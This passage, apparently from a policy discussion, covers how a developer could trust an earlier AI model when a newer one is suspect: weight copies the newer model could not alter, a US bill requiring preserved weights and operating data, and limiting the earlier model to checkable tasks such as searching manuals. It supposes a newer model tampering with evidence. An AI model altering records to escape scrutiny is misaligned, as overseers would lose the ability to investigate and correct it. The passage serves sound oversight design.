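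The evidence for trusting the earlier model has to predate the emergency. The developer would need a copy of that model's weights stored where the newer model could not have altered them, along with test results and a record of its behavior in use. The American bill would help investigators compare the two versions, because it requires a company under an order to preserve the suspect model's weights and operating data. The comparison could take weeks. Until it was finished, a control room could reasonably let the earlier model search manuals, where staff can check its answers against the page, but not switch a power line.
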